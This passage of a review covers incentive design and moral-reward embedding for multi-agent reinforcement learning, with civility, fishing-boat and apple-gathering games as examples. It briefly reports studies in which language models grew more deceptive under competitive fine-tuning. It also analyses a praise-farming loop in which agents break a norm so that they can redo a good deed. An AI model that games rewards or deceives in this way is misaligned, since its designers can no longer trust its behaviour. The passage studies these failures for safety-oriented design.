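Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the Stag Hunt, and only there did it continue after the incentives ended. It is not an equilibrium in the civility game, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so walkers who kept learning from their original rewards would probably go back to throwing litter. The two boats have Stag Hunt payoffs, so they could keep using the treatment plant after a temporary scheme ended. A designer can therefore tell whether a temporary reward can be enough by checking whether the aligned joint policy is stable.

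A study of electricity use suggests that partial adoption can also work when good conduct is already an equilibrium. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, modelled two consumers who both want to run an appliance at the same time of day. If both do, congestion costs each 1. If one moves to another time, that consumer bears a cost of 1.5 and the other bears no cost. Taking turns costs each an average of 0.75 per round, and it is an equilibrium of the repeated game if the consumers are patient enough. In simulations with less patient consumers, most populations settled on the congested time, but an added reward for mutual cooperation led them to take turns instead.

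Perera and colleagues then gave the added reward to only one of two populations. Both had lower costs than if neither had received it. When patience was low, the population without the reward gained more, because the other was more likely to move its appliances first. In the civility game, by contrast, a lone adopter loses 1.08 and its neighbour gets all the benefit.

Language models also respond to payoffs introduced after their original training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models further on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Most measures of harmful content rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One model's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, while the other's rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%. The second model's disinformation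 on social media fell, so competition does not always increase harmful content.

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had language-model agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own strategies after seeing the results. When the rules allowed deception, one model's share of wins rose from 12% to 56% as its false claims became more frequent. The models already made false claims in at least 84% of single-round contests before any rewriting, so the study is better evidence that competition intensifies existing deception than that competition creates it.

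### Fines, subsidies and compensation

Somebody has to pay or charge agents to change the payoffs they face in the world. Economists call the design of rules for such payments mechanism design. Garrido-Merchán points out that writing a reward function for one agent is mechanism design with a single participant. With several agents, the designer has to predict an equilibrium instead of one agent's best policy.

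A simple subsidy can change what a selfish learner does. In an experiment in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), a Q-learning agent moves along a line and chooses between a fast action that pollutes heavily, a slower one that pollutes less, and a costly detour that reduces existing pollution. With the subsidy, the agent took the detour more often early in each episode, and pollution fell.

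Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, calculate how much an outside party must pay to bring about a chosen outcome if it can promise money but cannot fine anyone or change the rules. They assume that it can observe what the players do, that the players trust it to pay, and that no player uses a dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The price of an outcome $z$ is the sum of every player's temptation to leave it:

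$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, z_{-i})\big],$$

where $U_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $x_i$ is any strategy that player $i$ could use instead of $z_i$, and $z_{-i}$ is what the others do. In the civility game, with only the two policies, the price of having both walkers act ethically is 1.08 + 1.08 = 2.16. This is the same sum as Garrido-Merchán's NashConv, so a test for stability also gives an estimate of the subsidy required.

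The price is zero exactly when the outcome is already an equilibrium. For example, the harbour could promise 2 to any boat that uses the plant while the other dumps. If the other boat dumps, a boat would then earn 2 by using the plant and 1 by dumping. If the other boat uses the plant, it would earn 4 by using the plant and 3 by dumping. Both boats would therefore use the plant, and the harbour would pay nothing. Finding the cheapest scheme is harder if several outcomes are acceptable, as when a game has many aligned joint policies. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that deciding whether a given budget is enough is then NP-hard.

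A designer with the power to collect money has cheaper options in the civility game.

| Scheme | Size needed | Cost per episode once both are ethical |
|---|---|---:|
| **Subsidy for each ethical walker** | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| **Fine for each unethical walker** | Just over 1.08 | 0 |
| **Compensation from an unethical walker to the other** | Just over 1.08 | 0 |

These figures assume perfect monitoring, which itself costs money. If the authorities catch only one unethical walker in four, the fine has to exceed 4.32. The authorities also cannot leave enforcement to the walkers, who both do better when neither is ethical and so would gain by agreeing never to report each other. Compensating victims for complaining doesn't solve this, because every victim also expects to be an offender. The fine therefore needs support from people who care about civility for its own sake, such as others who use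 the street.

### Incentives that adapt

Fixed fines and subsidies require the designer to know the payoffs in advance. Baumann and colleagues' planner learns the incentives instead. It predicts how a reward or punishment will change each player's next learning step, and chooses the incentives that will most improve the players' total return after that step. In the prisoner's dilemma, it began by rewarding cooperation, which required little total reward because cooperation was rare. Once the players usually cooperated, it switched to punishing defection, by then the rarer choice, and the total incentives it gave out fell towards zero.

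The planner was less reliable when it had less information or could not add rewards of its own. When it had to estimate returns from samples of play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 98.7% to 61.3%, and the average incentive per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. When it could only move rewards from one player to the other, cooperation was 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma but 69.2% in the Stag Hunt, with large differences between runs. Moving rewards between players cannot make mutual defection less attractive to both at once.

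Agents can also reward each other. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), each agent learns how much to reward the others for their actions. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that this method produced cooperation in a standard prisoner's dilemma but worked less well when they rescaled the payoffs, even though the conflict of interest was the same. Fixed moral rewards have the same weakness. If every payoff in the civility game became ten times larger, the temptation would be 10.8, and a fine of 2 would no longer deter anyone. Altmann and colleagues expect payoffs to change when agents move from simulation to reality, where sensors are noisy and prices shift.

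Altmann and colleagues' alternative, DRIVE, sets the incentives by comparing agents' rewards. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this from its own average reward, and the two agents use the difference to adjust their rewards. With two agents and steady payoffs, the exploiter and the victim in effect swap rewards. Altmann and colleagues prove that the method favours cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma and that shifting or rescaling the payoffs makes no difference.

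In the civility game, swapping the two walkers' rewards when only one is ethical would give the unethical walker 4.37 and the ethical one 6.38. Each walker would then get 0.93 more by being ethical, whatever the other did. The swap would work here because throwing litter makes the thrower better off than the victim. It would not deter a wrong that harmed only people outside the game, since the agents' rewards would not differ.

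Baumann and colleagues' planner would not help in the civility game. It aims to maximise total return, which is highest when both walkers are unethical, so a designer would have to give it a different goal, such as minimising norm violations. Both the planner and DRIVE would do harm with the two shops that undercut each other, where a norm forbids keeping prices high. The planner would reward the shops for raising their prices together, and DRIVE would penalise whichever shop charged less.

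## Computing the smallest moral weight that works

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose the penalty and praise of 10 for the civility game by hand. Guessing is harder in a game whose returns nobody has worked out, and ethical embedding replaces the guess with a calculation. The designer keeps the agent's own reward and the moral reward apart, works out how much of each the competing policies earn, and only then merges them with a moral weight $w$:

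$$R = R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E)$$

The aim is to find the least $w$ at which the best moral policy also earns the agent the most.

### Policies as lines

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, solved this problem for a single agent. They want the agent to learn the ethically aligned policy with the highest return in its own reward.

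At weight $w$, a policy's total return is $V_0 + w\,(V_N + V_E)$. Plotted against $w$, this is a straight line with intercept $V_0$, the policy's individual return, and slope $V_N + V_E$, its moral return. A selfish policy's line starts high and may slope downwards, while a moral policy's line starts lower and slopes upwards.

The paper's example is a version of the civility game with one learner, for which three policies matter. The learner finds litter in its path while the other walker follows a fixed policy. The moral rewards are still 10 and −10, and the discount factor is still 0.7.

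| Policy | Own return | Moral return | Best when $w$ is |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| **Throw the litter at the other walker** | 4.67 | −10 | below 0.24 |
| **Avoid the other walker and push it aside** | 2.27 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| **Take it to the wastebasket** | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The walker's own returns are for arriving on the fourth, fifth and sixth ticks, so each step up in conduct delays arrival by one tick. The praise comes on the fifth tick, so it is worth $0.7^4 \times 10 = 2.4$.

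Throwing the litter and pushing it aside earn the same when $4.67 - 10w = 2.27$, which gives $w = 0.24$. Pushing it aside and using the wastebasket earn the same when $2.27 = 0.59 + 2.4w$, which gives $w = 0.7$. Using the wastebasket starts to earn more than throwing at a weight of about 0.33, but a designer who chose that weight would get an agent that pushes the litter aside. At a weight of 0.5, throwing earns −0.33, pushing aside earns 2.27 and using the wastebasket earns 1.79.

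The policies that are best at some weight make up the convex hull. Other policies can be reasonable compromises without being best at any weight. For example, a fourth policy with an own return of 1.2 and a moral return of 1 would beat pushing the litter aside only at weights above 1.07 and beat the wastebasket only at weights below 0.44, so no weight would select it. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) gives this as a reason why trying one weight after another cannot recover every trade-off between reward and violations.

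That limitation does not affect ethical embedding, because it targets the highest moral return rather than a compromise. If some policy achieves both the fewest penalties and the most praise, its line is at least as steep as any other. The line of any policy with a lower moral return must lie below it once $w$ is large enough. A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a largest crossing point, and any weight above it works.

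The 2021 algorithm turns this argument into three steps:

1. Compute the part of the convex hull that weights of this form can reach.
2. Pick out the policy on it with the fewest penalties and the most praise.
3. Solve for a weight at which that policy beats every other policy on the hull, in every state.

The first step takes nearly all the computing time. With $n$ policies on the hull, it takes on the order of $n \log n$ times as long as solving the same problem with a single reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues shortened the last step in their 2022 article on instilling moral values. Along the top of the diagram, each line is followed by a steeper one, so the final crossing is always between the two steepest lines on the hull. The designer can ignore the other lines, which in the litter example means ignoring the policy of throwing.

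The 2022 article also reduces the penalty and praise from 10 to 1, and finds a weight of 7 instead of 0.7. Using the wastebasket therefore adds 7 to the agent's reward in both versions. Multiplying the whole moral reward by a constant divides the weight by the same constant, so their product doesn't change.

### Why the smallest weight

In theory, every weight above 0.7 leads to the same policy. In *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) prefer the smallest because it keeps down the cost of the added rewards, changes the environment as little as possible, and avoids unstable learning, in which agents may ignore their own goals.

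The litter example shows how a large weight could lead an agent to neglect its own goal. Suppose the walker uses the wastebasket but then dawdles for one tick, which lowers its own return from 0.59 to −0.59. At a weight of 0.71, dawdling cuts its total return from 2.29 to 1.11. At a weight of 1,000, it cuts the total from 2,400.59 to 2,399.41, a loss of 0.05% that a learner could easily miss.

The smallest weight leaves almost no margin for error. At 0.71, the agent earns 2.29 by using the wastebasket and 2.27 by pushing the litter aside. If reaching the goal were worth 21 instead of 20, it would earn 2.46 by using the wastebasket and 2.51 by pushing the litter aside, so it would stop using the wastebasket. A designer who is unsure of the agent's own rewards should therefore choose a weight well above the minimum.

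### From one agent to several

With several agents, the lines move. How much a policy earns depends on what the others do, so a weight that is enough against one set of neighbours may be too small against another. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, deal with this by looking for policies that stay best whatever the others do. They use three definitions:

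- An ethical policy has the highest $V_N$ and the highest $V_E$ that the agent could achieve against the others' current policies.
- A best-ethical policy has the highest own return among the ethical policies.
- A best-ethically-dominant policy is one that no change in the others' behaviour can displace. Whatever they do, no policy has a higher $V_N$ or $V_E$, and no ethical policy has a higher own return.

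A joint policy is a best-ethical equilibrium if every agent's policy is best-ethical, meaning that each agent puts the moral objective first and does as well for itself as that allows. Such an equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the civility game, two civil walkers can be in a best-ethical equilibrium even though each would get a higher individual return by throwing litter. The moral weight has to be large enough to offset that gain.

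If every agent has a best-ethically-dominant policy, the existence theorem guarantees that some weight makes those policies dominant in the merged game. This is because, with the other agents' policies fixed, switching from the best-ethically-dominant policy to another ethical policy cannot raise an agent's individual return. Switching to an unethical policy lowers its moral return, and a large enough weight makes that loss outweigh any gain in individual return.

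Dominance also makes learning easier, because a dominant policy stays best while the other agents are still learning. Each agent can therefore learn its policy alone with ordinary Q-learning.

In their 2022 workshop paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues wanted a weight at which all Nash equilibria of the merged game are best-ethical. Their 2023 paper sets a weaker condition, which requires only one dominant equilibrium that is best-ethical and allows other equilibria to remain. Since one ethically deficient equilibrium is enough for a dilemma, only a weight that meets the 2022 condition is sure to remove the dilemma.

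A weight exactly at the crossing point meets only one of the two goals. A walker whose lines cross at exactly 0.7 earns 2.27 at that weight whether it uses the wastebasket or pushes the litter aside. Using the wastebasket is then dominant, but an equilibrium in which the walker pushes the litter aside remains. The workshop paper avoids this tie by adding a small amount to the weight.

### Two rounds of one-agent problems

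The multi-agent method splits the game into one-agent problems twice, first to find the target behaviour and then to find the weight, so it never solves the whole game at once.

To find the target joint policy, the designer takes each agent in turn and fixes any policies for the others. This leaves a single-agent problem with two rewards, which the designer solves by ranking the moral reward above the agent's own. This takes no longer than solving for a single reward. The resulting policies together form the target. It doesn't matter which policies the designer fixes for the other agents, because a best-ethically-dominant policy is best against all of them.

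To find the weight, the designer runs the 2021 algorithm for each agent in turn while holding the others to their target policies. Each run gives the smallest weight that would keep that agent ethical when the others are ethical. The designer then uses the largest of these weights for every agent. Separate weights would also work, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues consider it unfair to offer some agents a stronger incentive than others for the same good conduct.

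The workshop paper applies this to a civility game in which walker R's goal is one cell nearer than walker L's. L needs a weight of 0.49 and R needs 0.7. Going to the wastebasket delays both by the same number of ticks, but L arrives later anyway, so discounting shrinks its loss more. L loses 1.18 in discounted reward and R loses 1.68, while both receive the same praise of 2.4. With a common weight of 0.71, two independent Q-learners both learned to use the wastebasket, and each collected about 6% less of its own reward per episode than it would have by being unethical.

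### What the method assumes

The theorem assumes that each agent has a best-ethical policy that does not depend on the other agents, but some simple games have no such policy. In the example of the heavy branch that two walkers can lift only together, a walker's best-ethical policy is to join in if the other always goes to the branch, and to walk past if the other never does. No single policy is best in both cases unless a walker can see in advance what the other will do. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues note that testing whether a Markov game has a dominant equilibrium is still an open problem, so a designer may be unable to check the assumption. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues, who extend the method to a larger game with five agents, describe assumptions of this kind as "hardly true" in large and realistic environments.

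Finding the weight requires a further assumption, which the 2023 paper calls Condition 1. Under this condition, if the target joint policy is a Nash equilibrium at some weight, it is also a dominant equilibrium at that weight. This means an agent needs the strongest incentive when everyone else is already behaving well. Without Condition 1, the theorem still holds and a sufficient weight exists, but the procedure may return a weight that is too small.

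Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues consider situations where a few agents can do all that morality requires. If several people are crossing a shallow pond when a child falls in, one rescuer is enough, and each person is most tempted to keep walking when they can rely on the others to help.

The two fishing boats show what can go wrong elsewhere. Suppose dumping breaks a norm, with a penalty of 1 multiplied by the moral weight. One boat's payoffs are then as follows.

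| | Other boat uses the plant | Other boat dumps |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Uses the plant** | 4 | 0 |
| **Dumps** | $3 - w$ | $1 - w$ |

Using the plant is the only ethical policy whatever the other boat does, so the theorem applies. The procedure assumes that the other boat uses the plant, compares the payoff of 4 for using the plant with $3 - w$ for dumping, and concludes that any positive weight is enough. But at a weight of 0.1, if the other boat dumps, a boat still gets 0.9 from dumping and 0 from using the plant. Mutual dumping remains an equilibrium until the weight exceeds 1.

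In Leibo and colleagues' terms, Condition 1 suits social dilemmas driven by greed better than those driven by fear. In a one-step game with the same penalty for every defection, it holds if defecting gains an agent at least as much against a cooperator as against a defector ($T - R \geq P - S$). The standard prisoner's dilemma and Chicken satisfy this, but the Stag Hunt does not, and neither does any other game where agents misbehave mainly because they expect others to. A designer of a small game can guard against this by repeating the calculation with the other agents misbehaving and using the largest weight found. This is still a weaker requirement than the 2020 inequality, which compares an aligned agent among the worst neighbours with an unaligned agent among the best.

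### Unequal agents and a donation box

The main experiment in the 2023 paper uses a variant of Gathering without the beam. Two agents move around a grid of twelve cells, three of which grow apples. At each step, an apple cell with no apple or agent on it has a 5% chance of growing a new apple. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive, but Agent 2 is better at gathering and always gets the apple when both step onto the same one. From any cell, agents can also put apples into a donation box or take them out.

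The value to embed is beneficence, and the rewards are as follows:

- **Own reward:** −1 for every step with fewer than 10 apples, +1 for gathering an apple and −1 for giving one away.
- **Normative reward:** −1 for taking from the box with 10 apples or more.
- **Praise reward:** 0.7 for donating with more than 10 apples when the box has room.

The discount factor is 0.8. To keep the game small, the agents see only whether they have no apples, too few, exactly enough or a surplus, and a similar summary of the box. This gives 18,432 states, compared with more than five million if they saw exact counts.

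Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues ran the procedure for boxes that hold 1, 5 and 15 apples and found weights of 2.2, 2.6 and 1.9. For the 5-apple box, Agent 2 needed only 1.6, but the common weight was 2.6 because the less efficient Agent 1 needed that much. Computing each weight took about an hour on a 12-core machine. Training the agents then took a day per box, with 60,000 episodes of 1,500 steps each. The table gives values at the end of each 400-step test run, averaged over 50 runs.

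| Rewards in training | Agent 1's apples | Agent 2's apples | Apples in the box | Runs in which both survive | Gini ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Own reward only** | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| **Box for 1, weight 2.2** | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| **Box for 5, weight 2.6** | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| **Box for 15, weight 1.9** | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

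Selfish agents never used the box, and Agent 1 starved in 60% of runs. With the moral reward, Agent 2 first gathered enough for itself and then began to donate. Agent 1 took the donated apples until it had enough, and later donated some of its own surplus. Even a box that held a single apple saved Agent 1 every time, because the apple could be replaced as often as needed.

The Gini ratio measures inequality. For two agents, the version used here is the difference between their holdings divided by the total, so 0 means equal shares and 1 means one agent has everything. The ratio falls steadily as the box gets bigger, even though both agents end with fewer apples. With the largest box, Agent 1 has about three fewer than with the smallest, and Agent 2 has about 13 fewer. The missing apples are in the box, where nobody needs them any more. Praise rewards filling the box whether or not anyone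 is hungry, so the survival rate is better evidence of beneficence than the Gini ratio.

The published weights also seem slightly too low to make agents donate at the earliest opportunity, as the definition of an ethical policy requires. Suppose an agent with 11 apples stands next to another apple. It can donate and then gather, or gather and then donate. The net reward for a donation is $D = 0.7w - 1$, so donating first gives $D + 0.8$ and gathering first gives $1 + 0.8D$. Donating first is better only if $D$ exceeds 1, which requires a weight above 2.86. The delay does little harm in this game because the apple still reaches the box, but it means an agent can pass the survival test without following the target policy in every state.

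### Agents that rank the objectives themselves

Instead of choosing a weight, a designer could give the agents the two rewards separately and have them rank one above the other. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested this with a version of Q-learning that follows such a ranking, using the box for 5 apples. When the agents put the moral reward first, both survived and the box filled up, but Agent 2 ended with about five fewer apples than under the merged reward, so the learned policies were ethical but not best-ethical. When the agents put their own reward first, only Agent 2 survived, much as in the original game.

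The researchers conclude that the merged reward makes the learning problem simpler and that the designer does not have to rely on the agents choosing the right ranking. The five-apple difference supports the first conclusion only weakly, because it comes from one algorithm in one small game. The second conclusion holds only if the designer, rather than the agents' owners, controls the rewards.

### Earning praise in a loop

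Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that the exact size of the rewards they define does not matter. If donating earned a praise of 2.34 instead of 0.7, the procedure would, they say, produce an environment that encourages the same equilibria. They base this on a theorem under which the designer can rescale penalties and praise separately.

The claim fails when the box is full. An agent with plenty of apples cannot donate to a full box, but it can take an apple out and put it back. Taking the apple costs it $w$ in penalties, and the paper's payoff table shows no gain in own reward to offset this. Returning the apple one step later earns the praise $b$ times $w$, minus 1 for giving an apple away. With the discount, the whole loop is worth

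$$-w + 0.8\,(bw - 1) = (0.8b - 1)\,w - 0.8.$$

With a praise of 0.7, the payoff from moving an apple into the box and back out is $-0.44w - 0.8$, which is negative at every weight. With a praise of 2.34, it is $0.872w - 0.8$, which is positive once $w$ exceeds about 0.92. An agent with no apples within reach would then do better by repeating this loop than by leaving the apple alone, and it would break a norm each time. A larger weight increases the loop's payoff, whereas according to the existence theorem any sufficiently large weight will work.

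Recomputing the weight does not solve the problem. The procedure's first round searches for the policy with the highest moral reward, and each pass through the loop now adds 0.872 to that reward. The target policy would therefore include the loop, and the second round would search for a weight that makes agents follow it. The procedure would not arrive at a weight of 0.78, which would seem suitable because the loop would lose 0.12 and a donation would be worth 1.82, the same as with a weight of 2.6 and the original praise.

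The rescaling theorem correctly states that multiplying the praise or the penalties by a positive number does not change which policies do best on each. But the existence theorem requires a single policy that does best on both, and this game has none, even at a praise of 0.7. A wealthy agent facing a full box earns the most praise by taking an apple out so that it can donate again, but it is penalized for taking the apple. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue informally that every agent has a best-ethically-dominant policy, which includes donating any surplus while the box has room, but they overlook that an agent can make room by taking an apple out.

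By the paper's definition, then, the gathering game has no ethical policy once the box is full. The experiment worked because the agents maximised the sum of penalties and praise, and with praise set at 0.7, the penalty for taking an apple outweighs the praise for returning it. Once the praise exceeds 1.25, the point at which $0.8b = 1$, an agent can increase the sum by breaking the norm to earn the praise. The definition of an ethical policy keeps penalties and praise separate to prevent this, but using a single weight combines them before the agent starts learning.

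The loop is even harder to avoid in the version of the game that Mayoral-Macau and colleagues use, where taking an apple from the box also earns the agent 1. With the same discount and a praise of 0.7, the loop's value is $0.2 - 0.44w$, which is positive only at weights below 0.45. With a praise of 2.34, its value is $0.2 + 0.872w$, which is positive at every weight.

Requiring a policy to maximise praise and norm compliance separately therefore gives the wrong answer in two ways. If a norm forbids undoing the good deed, as in the gathering game, there may be no ethical policy. If no norm forbids it, an ethical policy has to keep undoing and repeating the deed to earn the most praise. A walker, for example, would have to keep taking litter out of the wastebasket and throwing it back in.

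A designer can fix the definition by ranking norms above praise, so that a policy has to earn the most praise it can without violating any norm. A wealthy agent would then leave a full box alone, however high the praise. The reward needs two weights instead of one to reflect this order. The 2021 paper starts with separate weights for norms and praise, and shows that they can be equal if an ethical policy exists. If none exists, the designer can raise only the weight on norms. With a praise of 2.34 and weights of 0.78 on praise and 2 on norms, the loop loses about 1.34.

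Ranking norms first does not prevent the wastebasket loop, because the loop breaks no norm. Giving a negative score to taking the litter out does not prevent it either, because the praise reward treats negative scores as zero. The designer has to forbid taking the litter out and set a penalty larger than the discounted praise for putting it back. The 2022 article sets a penalty of 1 for every violation and limits praise to at most 1 for any act. This guarantees a large enough penalty when one violation is followed by one good deed, but not when a single violation makes several good deeds possible, as when the robot steals once and gives to charity twice.

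## Larger games and several moral values

The exact method for computing a moral weight works only in small games because it learns each agent's best policy with a table that holds an estimate for every action in every state. The two-agent gathering game had 18,432 states. With five agents on the original Gathering map of 16 by 32 cells, the game has more than $10^{64}$ states, far too many for a table.

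A neural network can replace the table because what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. However, the exact method's guarantee does not cover deep reinforcement learning, and the method assumes that every agent sees the whole map.

### Finding a weight by retraining

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues gave up the guarantee and replaced the exact calculations with rounds of deep reinforcement learning:

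1. Train all the agents with a heavy moral weight, which was 10 in their experiment. The result is the reference policy.
2. Train them with a weight of zero.
3. For each agent, compute the weight at which its total return is the same under both joint policies.
4. Take the largest of these weights, add a small margin and retrain.
5. Stop if the agents now do as well as under the reference policy. Otherwise, compare the new joint policy with the reference and repeat from step 3.

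If $\pi_r$ is the reference policy, $\rho$ the other joint policy and $V^i_M$ the moral return of agent $i$, the crossing in step 3 is at

$$w^i = \frac{V^i_0(\rho) - V^i_0(\pi_r)}{V^i_M(\pi_r) - V^i_M(\rho)}.$$

The numerator is the individual return the agent gives up by following the reference policy, and the denominator is the moral return it gains.

In the experiment, five agents gathered apples on the large map, and each saw only the 9 by 9 area around it. An agent needed 15 apples to survive, and the donation box held 10. Agents 3 and 5 picked up every apple they stepped on, while the other three often failed and lost the apple. The agents learned by independent PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common deep learning method, with a separate network for each agent. Each round of training took 80,000 episodes of 500 steps. The crossings in the last column are derived from the published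 returns.

| Agent | Own return, weight 10 | Moral return, weight 10 | Own return, weight 0 | Moral return, weight 0 | Crossing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **1** | −319.85 | 0.47 | −498.88 | 0 | −381 |
| **2** | −335.38 | 0 | −499.51 | 0 | undefined |
| **3** | −137.98 | 20.92 | −92.82 | −0.53 | 2.1 |
| **4** | −265.34 | 0 | −498.55 | 0 | undefined |
| **5** | −164.65 | 15.33 | −125.33 | −0.28 | 2.5 |

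Agent 5 gives up 39.32 of its own return and gains 15.61 in moral return, so its crossing is at a weight of about 2.5. This is the largest of the five crossings, and adding the margin made the next weight 2.6.

For agents 2 and 4, the formula divides by zero because their moral return is zero under both policies. Both do better for themselves under the reference policy, so they need no incentive. Agent 1's negative crossing also means that it needs no incentive. But if an agent did worse for itself under the reference policy and its moral return stayed the same, no weight could make up the loss.

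Retraining with a weight of 2.6 was enough for all five agents to survive in every simulation. With a weight of zero, at least one agent died in every simulation. At 2.6, the box was full at the end of 95% of simulations, and the agents committed no unethical acts in 1,000 simulations. If the published returns are undiscounted totals, as seems likely from their size, agents 3 and 5 together donated about 53 apples per episode, close to the 55 needed to give three agents 15 apples each and fill the box.

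### What the approximation loses

A clean record over 1,000 simulations is strong evidence but not proof. An agent that misbehaved in 0.3% of episodes would still have about a 5% chance of producing it.

The weight of 2.6 may also be well above the minimum. Under the policy learned at 2.6, every agent earned more for itself than under the reference policy, and none had a lower moral return. The reference policy was therefore not best-ethical. With the better policy as the reference, the crossings would be about 1.5 for agent 3 and 0.8 for agent 5. The algorithm stops at the first weight that works, so it never tries a lower one.

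Another problem is that the formula compares an ethical agent among ethical neighbours with a selfish agent among selfish neighbours, whereas a Nash equilibrium depends on what one agent gains by changing alone. In the civility game, two unethical walkers get 5.45 each and two ethical walkers get 5.30 each. If ethical conduct had a moral return of 1 and unethical conduct 0, the formula would give a weight of 0.15, but a walker gains 1.08 by being unethical while the other is ethical. Retraining corrects this slowly, because each failed round is only guaranteed to raise the weight by the margin. If each round added only a margin of 0.09, the walkers would need eleven rounds of retraining before the weight passed 1.08.

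Each round also finds only one equilibrium. Suppose the two fishing boats, trained at a weight of zero, happen to learn to use the treatment plant. Their returns match the reference, so the algorithm stops and outputs a weight of zero, even though mutual dumping is still an equilibrium at that weight.

### Halving the interval

In a longer paper, *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues kept the idea of a reference policy but changed how to find the policy and the weight. They trained the reference policy with a lexicographic method, which ranks rewards instead of weighting them. The agent maximises the top-ranked reward first, and uses the next one only to choose among policies that tie on the first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had introduced such methods for a single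 agent, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues extended one of them to several agents.

They then used binary search to find the smallest sufficient weight, assuming that 0 was too low and 10 was high enough. At each step, they tested the midpoint and kept the half that had to contain that weight. A weight was sufficient if the agents' summed moral return came within 4 of the reference policy's. They stopped once the interval was narrower than 0.2.

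They tried this search on two versions of the game, each with five agents, a survival threshold of 40 apples and a box that holds 15. Efficient agents had an 85% chance of picking up an apple, and inefficient agents had a 15% chance. With two efficient agents, the search tested weights of 5, 2.5, 1.25, 1.875, 2.19 and 2.34, and settled on 2.5. With four efficient agents, it settled on about 1.72. The table shows how often all five agents survived.

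| Training | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Own reward only** | 10% | 66% |
| **Moral reward ranked first** | 100% | 99% |
| **Merged reward at the chosen weight** | 100% | 98% |

Weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' own returns and barely improved their moral returns. The procedure took seven training runs per version of the game.

The agents in the last row learned independently, while the search used a method that pools agents' observations during training. This gives some support to the claim that agents trained by third parties would also learn to be ethical, though both methods are variants of PPO.

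Because the test adds up moral returns, it can miss a change in how one agent fares. In the game with four efficient agents, the total was 29.05 under the reference policy and 29.25 after training with the merged reward, well within the tolerance of 4. But the one inefficient agent's own return fell from −7.93 to −18.10, because the efficient agents gathered more apples and left it fewer. With that tolerance, the test can also miss four unjustified withdrawals from the box, each with a penalty of 1, so a designer should count violations separately.

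Binary search is also sensitive to training runs that fail by chance. If the run at a weight of 5 had failed, the search would have discarded every lower weight and returned one above 5. All these results come from variants of the gathering game. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues plan to adapt a cleaning game next, but say researchers first need to build more multi-agent environments with ethical objectives.

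### Ranking several values

A self-driving car should protect pedestrians, spare its passengers a bumpy ride and reach its destination. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues handle such cases with a value system, a set of values in order of priority. They treat the agent's own goal as a value called achievement, which can never come first. A policy is ethical if it is lexicographically best, so when safety ranks above comfort, no gain in comfort makes up for any loss of safety.

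In one example, an agent has four actions, whose rewards for three values, in order of priority, are (8, 4, 3), (8, 1, −2), (2, 5, 3) and (−1, 5, 4). An agent that follows the priority order picks the first action, because it ties with the second on the top value and is better on the next. With weights of 4, 3 and 1, the totals are 47, 33, 26 and 15, so an agent that maximises the weighted sum also picks the first action.

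Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for every finite problem with one agent. With two values, the argument is the same as for a single moral weight. Any weight on the higher-ranked value preserves the ranking if it exceeds the last crossing point. The designer can then treat the weighted pair as one value and repeat the step with a third, higher-ranked value.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* argues that there is generally no straightforward way to write ranked objectives as a single reward. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that weights exist. A designer still has to solve the environment to find them, and they may not work in other environments.

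The car earns 14 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it. It also receives a safety penalty of 10 for hitting a pedestrian and a comfort penalty of 10 for driving over a bumpy area. The procedure found weights of 0.75 for safety, 0.55 for comfort and 1 for achievement. With these weights, the car learned to avoid all penalties, which reduced its own return from 10 to 6. It never had to choose between safety and comfort, so the weights only had to make the penalties outweigh the gain from arriving sooner. On a different map, it might have to either hit a pedestrian once or cross two bumpy areas. Hitting the pedestrian would lower its reward by at most 7.5, and the bumps would lower it by at least 11 before discounting, so it would hit the pedestrian even though safety ranks above comfort. A designer who reused the weights on the new map would get no warning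 of this.

If only the ranking changes, not the map, finding new weights is quick because the convex hull already contains the best policy for every possible ranking. Computing the hull takes longer. In a test environment with one dimension per value and seven positions along each dimension, it took 6 seconds with four values, 49 seconds with five, 12 minutes with six and nearly five hours with seven. Each extra value also multiplied the number of states by seven.

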